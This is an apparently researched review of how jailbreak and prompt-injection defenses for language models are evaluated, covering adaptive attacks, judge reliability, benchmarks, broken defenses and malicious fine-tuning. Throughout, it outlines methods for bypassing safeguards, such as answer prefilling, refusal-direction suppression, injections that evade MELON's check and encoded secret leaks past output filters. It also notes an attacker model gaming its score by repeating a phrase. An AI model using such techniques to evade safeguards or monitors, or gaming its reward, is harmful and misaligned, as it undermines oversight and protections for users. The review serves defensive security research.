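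The search takes far more computation than an attack on an image classifier, which may need only a few dozen gradient computations. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) ran GCG with its default 500 steps and 512 candidates per step, or 256,000 queries for each harmful request. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) reported that one attack on a fairly small model took 20 minutes on a powerful processor.

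Nobody designed GCG to beat a particular defense, so it is not an adaptive attack on its own, even though it fits its string to whichever model it attacks. The same is true of projected gradient descent, which also fits its changes to each model.

A perplexity filter, a simple defense that rejects improbable text, blocks most of GCG's strings because they usually look like gibberish. Chao and colleagues found that strings made for unprotected Vicuna worked on 80% of requests without the filter and on 3% with it. A popular jailbreak written by a person worked on 90% with or without it. A researcher who tested the filter only with GCG would have thought it nearly perfect. An adaptive attack would look for text that reads naturally.

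### No limit on the input

Jailbreaks have no natural equivalent of the bound ε on image changes, because a model should refuse to help build a weapon however the user asks. Researchers therefore usually let the attacker write anything. Rando and colleagues point out that the attacker still needs some limit, since an attacker could supply harmful text and ask the model to repeat it, which reveals no interesting weakness.

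Without a bound, a failed attack is even harder to interpret than it was for images, because researchers also lose two of the warning signs of a faulty attack. They can't enlarge ε to check whether the attack succeeds more often, and the failure of an unlimited attack is no longer suspicious in itself, since nobody can guarantee that some text will make a given language model comply.

One alternative is to measure the attacker's effort. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, estimates the cost of reliably jailbreaking a model into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Of the four models tested, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI found no jailbreak that worked across requests for less than an estimated $14,000. Unlike ε, this cost depends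 on the attacker's skill and can drop as soon as someone finds a better attack.

### Judging the answer

A program can score an attack on a classifier by comparing two labels, but scoring a jailbreak requires reading the answer and deciding whether it is harmful. Three experts who did this for Chao and colleagues agreed about 95% of the time. Most studies instead use an automated judge, usually another language model. Chao and colleagues compared six such judges with the experts' majority vote on 300 responses.

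| Judge | Agrees with experts | Harmless responses it flags | Harmful responses it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for set phrases | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| HarmBench's classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

These figures depend heavily on the test data. In tests on their own data, Mazeika and colleagues found that the HarmBench classifier's labels matched human labels 93% of the time.

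*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested judges on 596 responses that people had labelled. HarmBench's classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful responses, and 83.5% of those it flagged were harmful. Three general chat models were right about 81% to 94% of the responses they flagged, but caught only 6% to 65% of the harmful ones. If the same rates held for an attack that succeeded on 50 of 100 requests, the measured success rate would be about 58% with HarmBench's classifier and 3% or 4% with the chat model that caught the fewest harmful responses.

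For image classifiers, measured robustness is an upper bound on true robustness, but for language models it can fall below the true value because the judge that scores attacks may count a failed attack as a success.

False alarms add up when an attack tries many times. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, an attack that collects 100 harmless responses has a 63% chance of counting as a success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes a case where an attack that samples many responses had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correcting for false alarms. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first.

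A defense can also exploit the judge by using an output filter that resembles it. The filter will block the responses that the judge would flag and let through the harmful ones that the judge misses. Chao and colleagues therefore forbid anyone submitting an attack or defense from using their judge.

### Skilled people and closed models

Automated attacks find worse cases than people do on images, but people often do better against language models because they can use persuasion, role-play and long conversations, which are hard to express as a loss function. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which broke 12 defenses, compared human contestants with an automated search on the same 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them after 800 queries. The comparison favors people, since one success by any participant was enough, and participants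 put more effort into some scenarios than others. AI agents that design attacks may also have narrowed the gap since.

Outsiders can reach many leading models only through a company's interface, so they can't compute gradients. Some interfaces reveal the probabilities of the next token or let the user write the start of the model's answer, and attackers have used both. The company can remove these features at any time. It can also change the model without telling anyone, and then nobody can repeat the experiment. Image defenses are by default tested against an attacker who knows everything, but for these models only the company and people it gives full access to can run such a test.

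### The case of prompt injection

Rando and colleagues apply their argument to six research areas. Prompt injection is a useful test of the argument because an attack's success is often clear. If the attacker wants an AI agent to send an email, a program can check whether the agent sent it.

A realistic test still needs an agent with working tools, and such environments take a lot of work to build and extend. Attackers can use any kind of malicious text and hide it in ordinary content. If the agent calls several tools in a row, the attacker often can't see the intermediate steps and so can't tell which part of the attack failed. Most attacks at the time were handwritten, and developers mainly trained their models to resist attacks that were already known.

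Rando and colleagues also answer three objections. The first is that small changes to images were always a toy problem and researchers are now working on the real one. They partly accept this, but say that a field that can't solve a precise problem is unlikely to solve a vague one. The second is that jailbreaks should be easier to stop, because the model only has to avoid certain outputs altogether. They reply that a user can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. The third is that newer models are visibly harder to attack. They think this may be true of typical attacks but see hardly any improvement against the worst ones.

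FAR.AI's results weaken this last reply somewhat, because a hundredfold difference in cost under identical conditions suggests that researchers can measure some real differences in security. But these are the costs of FAR.AI's own attacks, and a better attacker might succeed for much less.

Rando and colleagues suggest that a paper make clear whether it studies a real threat or a scientific question. For scientific questions, they recommend small, formal problems that researchers can test rigorously.

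### HarmBench and JailbreakBench

In early 2024, two groups tried to standardize how attacks are evaluated. One of them, Mazeika and colleagues, found at least nine different methods in earlier papers. Even the length of the answer that the judge reads could change the attack success rate by up to 30%.

HarmBench standardizes the requests, the answer length and the judge. It has 510 harmful behaviors, 110 of which involve images, and reserves most of them for final testing. Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attacks on 33 models and defenses. Each attack did badly on at least one model, though every model was vulnerable to at least one attack.

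HarmBench introduced R2D2, a form of adversarial training that uses GCG. GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time against the model trained with R2D2, compared with about 30% against the next most resistant models. R2D2 helped much less against attacks unlike GCG.

JailbreakBench has 100 harmful behaviors, plus 100 harmless ones on the same topics to check whether a defense refuses everything. It standardizes the judge and archives the text of successful jailbreaks. Five of the people behind it had worked on RobustBench, and its leaderboard uses RobustBench's code.

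Unlike RobustBench, JailbreakBench has no standard attack, because Chao and colleagues expected the right attack to differ from one defense to another. In their own first tests of defenses, they reused jailbreaks made for the undefended models. They called this possibly the simplest kind of evaluation and noted that it gives only a lower limit on how often a better attack would succeed.

Neither HarmBench nor JailbreakBench has done for language models what RobustBench did for image classifiers. HarmBench runs the same attacks on every defense, but those attacks are a weaker guide to robustness than AutoAttack is for ordinary classifiers. JailbreakBench accepts adaptive attacks but can't ensure that any two defenses it lists have faced equally strong ones. In *SoK*, a 2026 review of jailbreak research, Xu, Hu and colleagues still found that evaluations were fragmented and often lacked standardized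 benchmarks.

JailbreakBench and HarmBench have been more useful as sources of components for other work. Within two months of JailbreakBench's release, other researchers were using its requests, archived jailbreaks and judge instructions. HarmBench's requests are also widely used, sometimes without its attacks. According to Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* page, the HELM Safety leaderboard gives the requests to models directly. A good score there shows that a model refuses plain harmful requests but doesn't measure how it handles an attacker.

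### Simple adaptive attacks in 2024

*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024; published at ICLR 2025) showed how much a fixed set of attacks could miss. Following Tramèr and colleagues' definition of an adaptive attack, they adapted the attack to each model but not to each request.

They started with a general request template they had tuned on GPT-3.5. Where the template wasn't enough, they rewrote it, added a string found by random search, or used a feature of the model's interface. Random search changes a few tokens at a time and keeps the changes that make the model more likely to agree, so it needs no gradients. The table shows success rates on 50 harmful requests, as judged by GPT-4.

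| Model | General template alone | Best earlier attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | 59% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | None | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | None | 100% |
| Gemma 7B | 20% | None | 100% |
| R2D2 | 8% | 61% | 100% |

They also reached 100% on six Claude models, from Claude 2.0 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, mostly by writing the start of the model's answer. The Claude 2.1 figure is doubtful because the judge raised many false alarms. Some earlier results in the table come from different sets of requests and judges, so the comparison is rough.

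The attack on R2D2 is the clearest example of adaptation. Adding random search to the general template raised the template's success rate only from 8% to 12%. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that R2D2 had learned to refuse requests followed by an odd string, so they switched to a different prompt structure, which worked 90% of the time on its own. This structure worked less well on other models, including Llama 2. R2D2 had thus learned to resist the attack used in its training, just as image classifiers trained on single-step examples had.

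These models are now old, so the attack success rates are weak evidence of how vulnerable current models are. The more lasting finding about method is that no single approach worked well on every model, and that testing with even a large set of fixed attacks could greatly overestimate robustness.

### An attacker that learns from refusals

Many newer tests use one language model to attack another over several rounds. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) uses 21 scenarios in which the attacker tries, for example, to get a password or a favorable review. The attacker has access to all its earlier attempts and the responses to them, but each attempt starts a new conversation for the defender. Three leading models played both roles in 945 contests, 315 for each defender.

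| Defender | Attack succeeds in round 1 | Succeeds within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The success rate was still rising when the contests ended, but the rise alone doesn't show that the attacker learned anything, because the attacker also had 15 chances instead of one. An attack that works 1% of the time would succeed at least once in 15 independent attempts about 14% of the time. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) makes the same objection to counting a success in any round, and scores only the last round.

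Jain and colleagues therefore ran a control on three scenarios. With 15 attempts each, attackers won 13 of 36 contests when they could see their earlier attempts and none when they couldn't. This is good evidence that the attackers learned from those attempts, though the sample is small. Jain and colleagues also replayed successful attacks, which worked again in 67% of trials on the same model but in only 12% on the other models. A fixed collection of attacks taken from other models would therefore have missed most of these failures.

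Learning from earlier attempts doesn't always help an attacker. In early experiments for *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), an attacker with ten rounds did no better than one that repeated its first round independently. One possible reason is that when first attempts often work, repeating them leaves little room for improvement. At a success rate of 20%, at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds 89% of the time. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) likewise found that 247 of one attack's 477 successes against Claude Fable 5 came at the first step.

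An attack that spans many rounds of conversation isn't necessarily adaptive either. *Rethinking Fraud Safety Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes a fixed script of increasingly insistent messages from an attacker that rewrites each message after seeing the defender's response.

An attacker model that only reacts to refusals is weaker than one that has been told how the defense works. It can change its whole strategy, which projected gradient descent can't, but it may not be able to tell from refusals why its attempts fail. Researchers who want to call their test adaptive should give the attacker model a description of the defense and let it plan around that.

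### Contests and layered systems

Contestants trying to break a defense usually adapt without being told to, since they see what fails and try something else. A successful entry refutes a claim of robustness as well as a successful algorithmic attack does. A contest that nobody wins is harder to interpret, because the result depends on the prize, the time allowed, what the participants knew about the defense and who took part. Other researchers also can't test the next defense with the same people.

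An adaptive attack on a layered system has to look for inputs that defeat all the layers at once, as with the image detectors. Testing each layer separately can't determine how often an attack beats the whole system. Suppose a company puts a filter in front of a model, and a researcher tests the same 100 inputs on each. If 60 get past the filter and 60 make the unfiltered model comply, anywhere from 20 to 60 do both. Attacks on a single layer are still useful for finding out which layer provides the protection.

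### What specialists now ask for

In November 2025, a seven-member working group on benchmarks, which included Andriushchenko, met at a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science center in Germany. *Security and Privacy of Large Language Models*, by Günnemann, Laskov and colleagues, presents the working group's recommendations, which are the views of a few specialists.

The group wants researchers to run several versions of each adaptive attack, because a language model may answer the same input differently each time. It also asks for shared test software that anyone can add an attack or a defense to. Benchmark contents should keep changing, since companies have an incentive to train their models on known tests. The group advises testing complete applications as well as the single jailbreak or injection that often causes the failure.

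Some of these aims conflict. An adaptive attack is tailored to one defense in one environment, so the group found it very hard to compare defenses tested with different attacks. Adaptive attacks are also expensive, and a broad benchmark multiplies the cost. The group noticed that many test cases in existing benchmarks succeed or fail together, and proposed finding a small representative set so that researchers can run stronger attacks on each case. It also wants papers to report how much money and time an attack takes, but warns against using those figures to artificially limit the attacker.

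## Whether the norm carried over to language-model defenses

Researchers who build defenses for language models now widely accept that they should test against adaptive attacks, but as of late 2025 many published defenses had either failed against a serious one or never been tested against one. The best evidence is *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke 12 defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections in October 2025. The developers of most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

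*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) recounts a 2025 study in which Zhan and colleagues attacked eight defenses against indirect prompt injection and bypassed each one more than half the time.

### Twelve defenses in four families

Three of the 12 defenses change only the prompt. Spotlighting marks the trusted text and tells the model to concentrate on it. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model focused on that request. RPO adds an instruction optimized against existing jailbreaks.

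Three other defenses retrain the model on adversarial examples. StruQ and MetaSecAlign do this to make the model resist prompt injections, and Circuit Breakers does it to disrupt the internal patterns that lead to harmful answers.

Four of the defenses are filters meant to detect malicious text: Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. The first three are small language models trained to tell harmless prompts from known attacks. Google keeps Model Armor's design private.

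The last two defenses rely on a secret. Data Sentinel gives a second model some untrusted text and instructs it to ignore the text and repeat a secret key. If the model fails to repeat the key, Data Sentinel flags the text as having hijacked it. MELON runs an agent twice, first normally and then with the user's request replaced by an instruction to summarize what the agent's tools returned. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction for that action probably came from the tools' output, not the user.

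Several of these defenses had passed peer review at leading conferences: Circuit Breakers at NeurIPS 2024, Data Sentinel at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2025, and MELON at ICML 2025.

Nasr and colleagues describe two common habits in testing language-model defenses. Researchers either reuse a fixed set of published malicious prompts that worked on an earlier model, or run a general attack such as GCG with little computation and without adapting it to the defense. Many tests of prompt injection defenses use AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an agent handles messages, files and travel bookings. It comes only with fixed attacks, which defenses could soon stop.

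### Four kinds of attacker

All four attackers repeat the same loop. They propose some text, score how well it works, keep the best attempts and use them to write new ones.

The gradient attacker is GCG. Nasr and colleagues used it only against RPO, because they consider gradient attacks on text unreliable.

In the reinforcement learning attack, a language model writes an attack, receives the defended system's response and a score, and tries again, up to five times. It goes through 32 such sessions for each test case, and training then adjusts its parameters to make successful approaches more likely. The attacker model also gets the methods section of the paper that proposed the defense.

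The search attack uses an evolutionary method. A language model rewrites earlier attempts, eight at a time, and a second model scores the results from 1 to 10. The search keeps a varied pool of good attempts to avoid converging on one idea too early, and it stops after 800 queries.

The fourth attacker was the public, in a contest with over 500 participants.

Only some of these attacks are adaptive in the strict sense. The reinforcement learning attacker knew how the defense worked, but the search attacker mostly learned from feedback, which for the filters included how suspicious each attempt had looked. Against MELON, on one model, the search succeeded 76% of the time without being told about the defense and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it. The informed attacker quickly found injections that take effect in the real run and stay inactive in MELON's second run. The 76% success rate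 was already enough to refute the original claim.

### Reported and adaptive success rates

The table shows results for the eight defenses that Nasr and colleagues tested on AgentDojo. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro for all of them except MetaSecAlign, in the last row, because it is itself a model. The fixed attack is the standard one that comes with AgentDojo.

| Defense | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds |
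|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% |
| MetaSecAlign | 73% | 5% (2% originally reported) | 96% |

Nasr and colleagues tested the other four defenses on the same benchmarks the defenses' inventors had used, or similar ones. Against RPO, the reinforcement learning attack succeeded on 98% of harmful requests and GCG on 96%. The reinforcement learning attack also succeeded on 100% of harmful requests against Circuit Breakers and in every case they tried against StruQ.

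Data Sentinel needed a different measure of attack success, because an attacker has to both get past the detector and make the main model do the attacker's task. Its inventors had reported that it missed almost no attacks. Nasr and colleagues got past the detector every time, and the model then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as without a defense. Their injections redefined the assigned task so that doing it also meant doing the attacker's task. This meets the definition of success in Data Sentinel's own test, though one could object that it is hardly an injection.

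The attack on Data Sentinel failed almost completely at first. Partway through training, a few attempts partly worked, and the attack then improved very quickly. Researchers who had stopped early would have reported that the defense was robust.

Nasr and colleagues write that fixed attacks on Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching succeeded as little as 1% of the time. That figure comes from adding Spotlighting to MetaSecAlign, where the fixed attack succeeded only 5% of the time even without it. On Gemini, Spotlighting lowered the rate only from 30% to 28%. Testing on a second model would therefore have shown that some of these defenses did very little.

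PIGuard did best, but it nearly halved the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed. GPT-5 Mini was harder to attack than Gemini. The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, and the search succeeded 75% of the time with no defense, 47% with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. This result doesn't fit well with Nasr and colleagues' conclusion that defenses that change the prompt add no robustness. But the search ran only once per scenario and its results vary a lot between runs, so the difference could shrink with more attempts.

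### The contest

The contest offered $20,000 in prizes for beating 40 AgentDojo challenges, which covered ten models and five defenses. Participants wrote an injection, watched the agent's reasoning and actions as it read the text, and then revised the injection. Shorter successful attacks earned more points, which encouraged participants to keep improving attacks that already worked. Participants produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against prompt sandwiching and 69 against MELON.

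As a group, the participants beat all 29 scenarios that the search also attempted, while the search beat 69% of them. Only three participants tried all 29 scenarios individually. The best of them beat 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

The organizers hid the models' names and didn't tell participants that a defense might be present. The participants adapted to what they saw, but they knew less than a white-box attacker would, so a successful attack is strong evidence of weakness.

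For a typical participant, some defenses made a difference. On one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defense and 0.4% with MELON. But on Gemini 2.5 Flash, submissions succeeded more often with Spotlighting (43.7%) than without it (28.8%). These percentages depend on who took part and how many hopeless attempts they submitted, so they are a poor guide to how robust each defense is.

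### Limits of the study

Nasr and colleagues warn that their figures can't be used to rank the defenses, because they tested them on different benchmarks and chose whichever attack seemed most promising for each. They also picked the 12 defenses for variety, so the results can't give a failure rate for all language-model defenses.

The attacks had no limit on computation, because the aim was to find out whether each defense could be broken at all, not how much computation that would take. Under this standard, a defense that can be broken by a day's work on a cluster of ordinary processors isn't secure. The lack of a limit mattered less on AgentDojo than one might expect. When the search succeeded against the defenses on Gemini, the median number of queries ranged from 14 to 46, which an attacker with a modest budget could afford.

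The reinforcement learning attack is harder for outsiders to repeat because it used a private model with no safety training, which most academics can't get. But anyone can check the resulting attacks on defenses whose code is public, and Nasr and colleagues checked by hand that their successes weren't scoring errors. This was necessary because in one test the attacker had learned to raise its score against StruQ by repeating a phrase many times.

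The study also leaves out defenses that plan an agent's actions before it reads untrusted text, such as CaMeL, which five of the researchers had helped build. The researchers give a good reason for the omission, that their attacks couldn't succeed in most of the chosen scenarios, and they suggest testing such defenses on tasks where the plan has to depend on what the agent reads. Even so, their finding that all 12 defenses failed doesn't apply to CaMeL and similar systems.

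### Is practice worse than a decade ago?

Nasr and colleagues write that adaptive testing of language-model defenses is "strictly worse" than it was in adversarial machine learning ten years earlier. They complain that when researchers do run an optimized attack, they usually take an existing one and don't adapt it to the defense.

Carlini and Tramèr, who know the earlier period well, are among the people making this claim. *The Attacker Moves Second*, which appeared at USENIX Security in 2026, also has authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich. But the people making the claim are comparing their own field's past with other people's current work, and they give examples but no count.

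Taken literally, the claim that language-model defenses are tested less rigorously than image defenses were isn't supported by the available counts for image defenses. None of the defenses in Carlini and Wagner's 2017 study had originally faced an adaptive attack, so the share for language-model defenses can't be lower. In 2015, Papernot and colleagues tested defensive distillation with an existing attack, just as many researchers now test language-model defenses with GCG.

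Some language-model researchers also did more. The DataSentinel paper trained its detector against attacks that adapt to it, then tested it with handwritten adaptive attacks as well as GCG. The JBShield paper changed GCG's objective to target its own jailbreak detector. The Progent paper, whose defense restricts what an agent may do, attacked the language model that writes the defense's rules. These evaluations look more like those of the image defenses that Tramèr and colleagues studied in 2020, which typically included adaptive attacks but were incomplete.

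The claim is more convincing as a complaint about how little researchers learned. In 2015, they had no long record of broken defenses to learn from. By 2025, they had one, along with detailed guidance, but many still tested against a list of old prompts. They also had weaker tools. Projected gradient descent was a strong attack on image defenses even when run unchanged, but GCG run unchanged on a language model may not be.

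### Circuit Breakers and JBShield

Other researchers have found similar failures. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) reports that Schwinn and Geisler reached a 100% success rate against both released Circuit Breakers models by making three changes to an attack that the defense's inventors had used themselves. The attack changes embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. An attacker can change these numbers gradually, like pixel values, so gradients work much better on them than on text.

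An embedding attack needs access to the model's internals, and its result may not match any text that a user could type. It is a fair test of the original claim because the Circuit Breakers paper reported robustness against it, but it can't show that ordinary users can jailbreak the model. The reinforcement learning attack by Nasr and colleagues provides that evidence because it uses ordinary text.

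Derya and Sunar attacked JBShield. This defense measures two signals inside the model, one for harmful content and one for a jailbreak attempt, and flags a prompt only if both are above their thresholds. Its inventors reported that GCG never succeeded on Llama 3 8B in some settings, even when they changed the attack's objective to weaken the harmful signal and strengthen the jailbreak signal.

The part of that objective that tried to raise the jailbreak score was of no use to the attacker. Suppose both thresholds are 0.5 and a prompt scores 0.8 for harm and 0.9 for jailbreaking. Lowering the harm score to 0.4 gets the prompt past the detector, whatever the jailbreak score is, so also trying to raise the jailbreak score can only help the defense.

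Derya and Sunar used GCG's search with a new two-part objective that keeps JBShield's harm score low and suppresses the internal signal that makes the model refuse. Earlier research had traced this refusal signal to a single direction in the model's activations. The attack does not target the jailbreak signal.

The attack on JBShield succeeded 46.2% of the time on average across five settings and 53.4% in the setting where it worked best. Against a version of JBShield that also tries to correct the model's behavior after detecting an attack, the rate reached 30.7%. These rates are far below those in the near-total breaks of other defenses, and they come from one fairly small model, but they still refute a reported rate of zero. Recalibrating JBShield with different numbers of example prompts didn't fix the weakness.

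Derya and Sunar had an interest in the outcome, since they propose a replacement for JBShield in the same paper. JBShield's inventors had formally followed the norm by testing it against an adaptive attack, but they chose the wrong objective for that attack, the same mistake made with several of the image defenses of 2020.

### Defenses against malicious fine-tuning

Companies that release a model's parameters face another kind of attacker. Anyone who downloads the model can fine-tune it (train it further on examples of their choice), and a fairly small number of harmful examples can undo its safety training. Some researchers try to prevent this by preparing the model before release.

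Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, survey fifteen such defenses. Some aim to stop the model from learning harmful behavior. Others let it learn but try to make its general abilities collapse in the process. Many rehearse the attack in advance, which the survey writes as

$$L_{\text{defense}}(\theta) = L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda\, R(\theta'), \qquad \theta' = \text{SimAttack}(\theta)$$

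Here θ is the model's parameters, and L_align is the usual loss for keeping the model safe and useful. SimAttack runs a short simulated attack and returns the altered parameters θ′. The penalty R is high if the altered model is what an attacker would want, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The weakness is that the simulated attack might last one step or a few dozen, while a real attacker can train for thousands.

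Zloczower and colleagues tested this by training for longer. They applied six of the fifteen defenses to each of four open models and fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs of 3,375 steps each. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 based on how useful the models' answers to harmful requests were.

All 72 models were more harmful at the end than at release, by 0.372 on average. The defenses made almost no difference by the end on Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, where the defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended model at 0.528.

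The results were less uniform than the count of 72 out of 72 suggests, because any increase counts and the smallest was only 0.022. A defense called VAA kept one model, Zephyr, at or below 0.069 throughout. But that model answered only 42.5% of general knowledge and reasoning questions correctly at release, compared with 66.4% for undefended Zephyr, so some of that safety came with a loss of usefulness. In some other runs, the attacker got a harmful model that had also lost some of its abilities.

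Zloczower and colleagues narrowed their claim between versions of their paper. An earlier version, *One Step to the Side* (2026), presented a "unified adaptive attack" that broke every type of defense in the survey. In the current version, they change only the length of training, so that nobody can attribute the result to an attack designed for a particular defense. They don't call this attack adaptive, and by the usual definition it isn't. Their result supports older, simpler advice from Carlini and colleagues to check whether a failed attack would succeed if it ran longer.

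Qi and colleagues found that changing details such as the random seed, the training software or the learning-rate schedule could overturn the original conclusions about two defenses, RepNoise and TAR.

### Nine ways to protect a secret

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether a chatbot could keep three secrets contained in its instructions. The attacker was a language model that wrote ten messages per round, built on the most successful ones, and could draw on more than 40 strategies. The test covered nine configurations, including one with no defense. The table shows how many rounds the attacker needed to reach a leak score of at least 0.9 out of 1.

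| Configuration | Rounds until a near-complete leak |
|---|---|
| No defense | 9 |
| Screening the user's messages | 39 |
| Security rules in the instructions | 49 |
| Tags around the user's text | 84 |
| Ranking the developer's instructions above the user's | 247 |
| Security rules before and after the other instructions | 277 |
| Output filter | None in 500 |
| All of these defenses combined | None in 500 |
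| All of them except the output filter | None in 500, but small leaks |

The output filter is ordinary software that blocks any response containing text from the chatbot's instructions. Deep and colleagues repeated the 500-round test three times with the filter alone and three times with all defenses combined, and recorded no leaks. They report a total of 15,000 attacks, but six runs of 5,000 would make 30,000.

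The filter's result is weaker than it looks because the program that scored leaks searched for exact copies of the secrets and of phrases from the instructions, and the filter blocked much the same thing. A response that spelled a secret backward or encoded it could get past the filter without being scored as a leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both tools miss encoded and reworded secrets.

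The filter also deprived the attack of feedback. The attack improved by keeping messages that earned a partial score, but every score was zero with the filter in place. This resembles gradient masking in image defenses. An attacker who knew about the filter would ask for the secrets in a form it doesn't recognize. A good adaptive test would do the same and use a scoring program that can decode the answers.

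The last row of the table also complicates the paper's conclusion that only output filtering withstood the attacks. Each leaked secret adds 0.3 to the score, and the highest score without the output filter was 0.1. With the other defenses combined, the model therefore leaked none of the three secrets in exact form over 5,000 attacks, only fragments of the surrounding instructions.

The finding that short tests can miss leaks is more reliable. After 25 rounds, the chatbot with security rules before and after its other instructions had leaked at most a short phrase. By round 277, it had leaked nearly everything. As with Data Sentinel, the attacker made almost no progress for a long time and then succeeded suddenly. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing, so they have a commercial reason to recommend long tests, but their data support the advice.

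### How common adaptive tests have become

Nobody appears to have counted how many language-model defenses come with an adaptive test, although a large review of the field would be the obvious place to do it. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) covers 41 papers on defenses against prompt injection, few enough to make a count feasible. The review of jailbreak research by Xu and colleagues has a table of 20 defenses with columns for, among other things, whether the code is public and how much computation each defense needs, but none for whether anyone tested the defense with an adaptive attack.

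Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*, collected 272 studies and ran 20 attacks on nine defenses under matched conditions. Their results are easier to compare than those from separate papers, and they show that some defenses turn a safe answer into a harmful one. But the evaluation was not adaptive, because it used the same set of attacks on every defense.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, by Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, compares seven defenses that control an agent's actions from outside the model, a small sample that gives a rough idea of whether the norm carried over. According to the abstract, all seven had faced only fixed attacks. The body of the paper corrects this, because Progent's developers had attacked their own system and CaMeL's developers had demonstrated ways for information to leak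 from theirs. So two of the seven defenses had developers who made some effort to break them, and only one had faced what Narisetty and colleagues call adaptive attacks.

Since October 2025, papers proposing defenses have increasingly treated testing against adaptive attacks as obligatory. Derya and Sunar call it a prerequisite for credible claims. The 2026 papers on CoDeL and APEX both report attacks optimized against the defenses they propose. Other examples are easy to find, but they don't show how common the practice is, because papers without an adaptive test don't draw attention to the omission.

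The word "adaptive" covers very different tests in these papers:

- *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) uses attackers that see whether an injection worked and then revise it. They learn from the results but don't work from a description of the defense.
- *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) assumes that attackers know about its defense, PATCHER, and tests four categories of attack. These include changes to the fine-tuning settings and to the loss. It also varies the number of fine-tuning steps, which is the weakness that Zloczower and colleagues exploited, and finds that PATCHER keeps its lead over other defenses. A constant lead doesn't mean that the model stays safe, however.
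- Shkolnikov (2026), in *Composable Trust for Language Models*, reports that a defense stopped 94% of attacks on a test set it hadn't seen and 87% under adaptive testing. Reporting both figures lets readers see how much the fixed test overstated.

Even a well-designed adaptive test can miss whole types of attack. *AutoPI* (2026) argues that a prompt-injection evaluation can overstate robustness if it omits some way of constructing the injected text, no matter how well the attacker adapts the others. Its method therefore searches for attacks that differ substantially from one another.

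Developers have also changed what they publish about their models. Anthropic reported how often an adaptive attacker succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the rate was 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. Reporting all three figures is much more informative than reporting a single rate. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 99% chance of succeeding within a hundred attempts. The reported 63.0% suggests that some targets were much harder than others.

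### How adaptive is a good recent test?

Derya and Sunar's replacement for JBShield, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), comes with one of the more careful recent tests. RTV measures how strongly a prompt activates the model's refusal signal at several layers and positions, which gives a list of 15 numbers, f. It then calculates how unusual this list is compared with those of ordinary harmless and harmful prompts, using the Mahalanobis distance:

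$$d(f) = \sqrt{(f-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f-\mu)}$$

μ is the average list for a group of known prompts, and Σ describes how the numbers normally vary together. A prompt scores high if its numbers are far from the average or combine in an unusual way. For example, a strong refusal signal in one layer and almost none in the next may be suspicious even if each value is common on its own. RTV needs no examples of jailbreaks, which should make it less dependent on known attacks.

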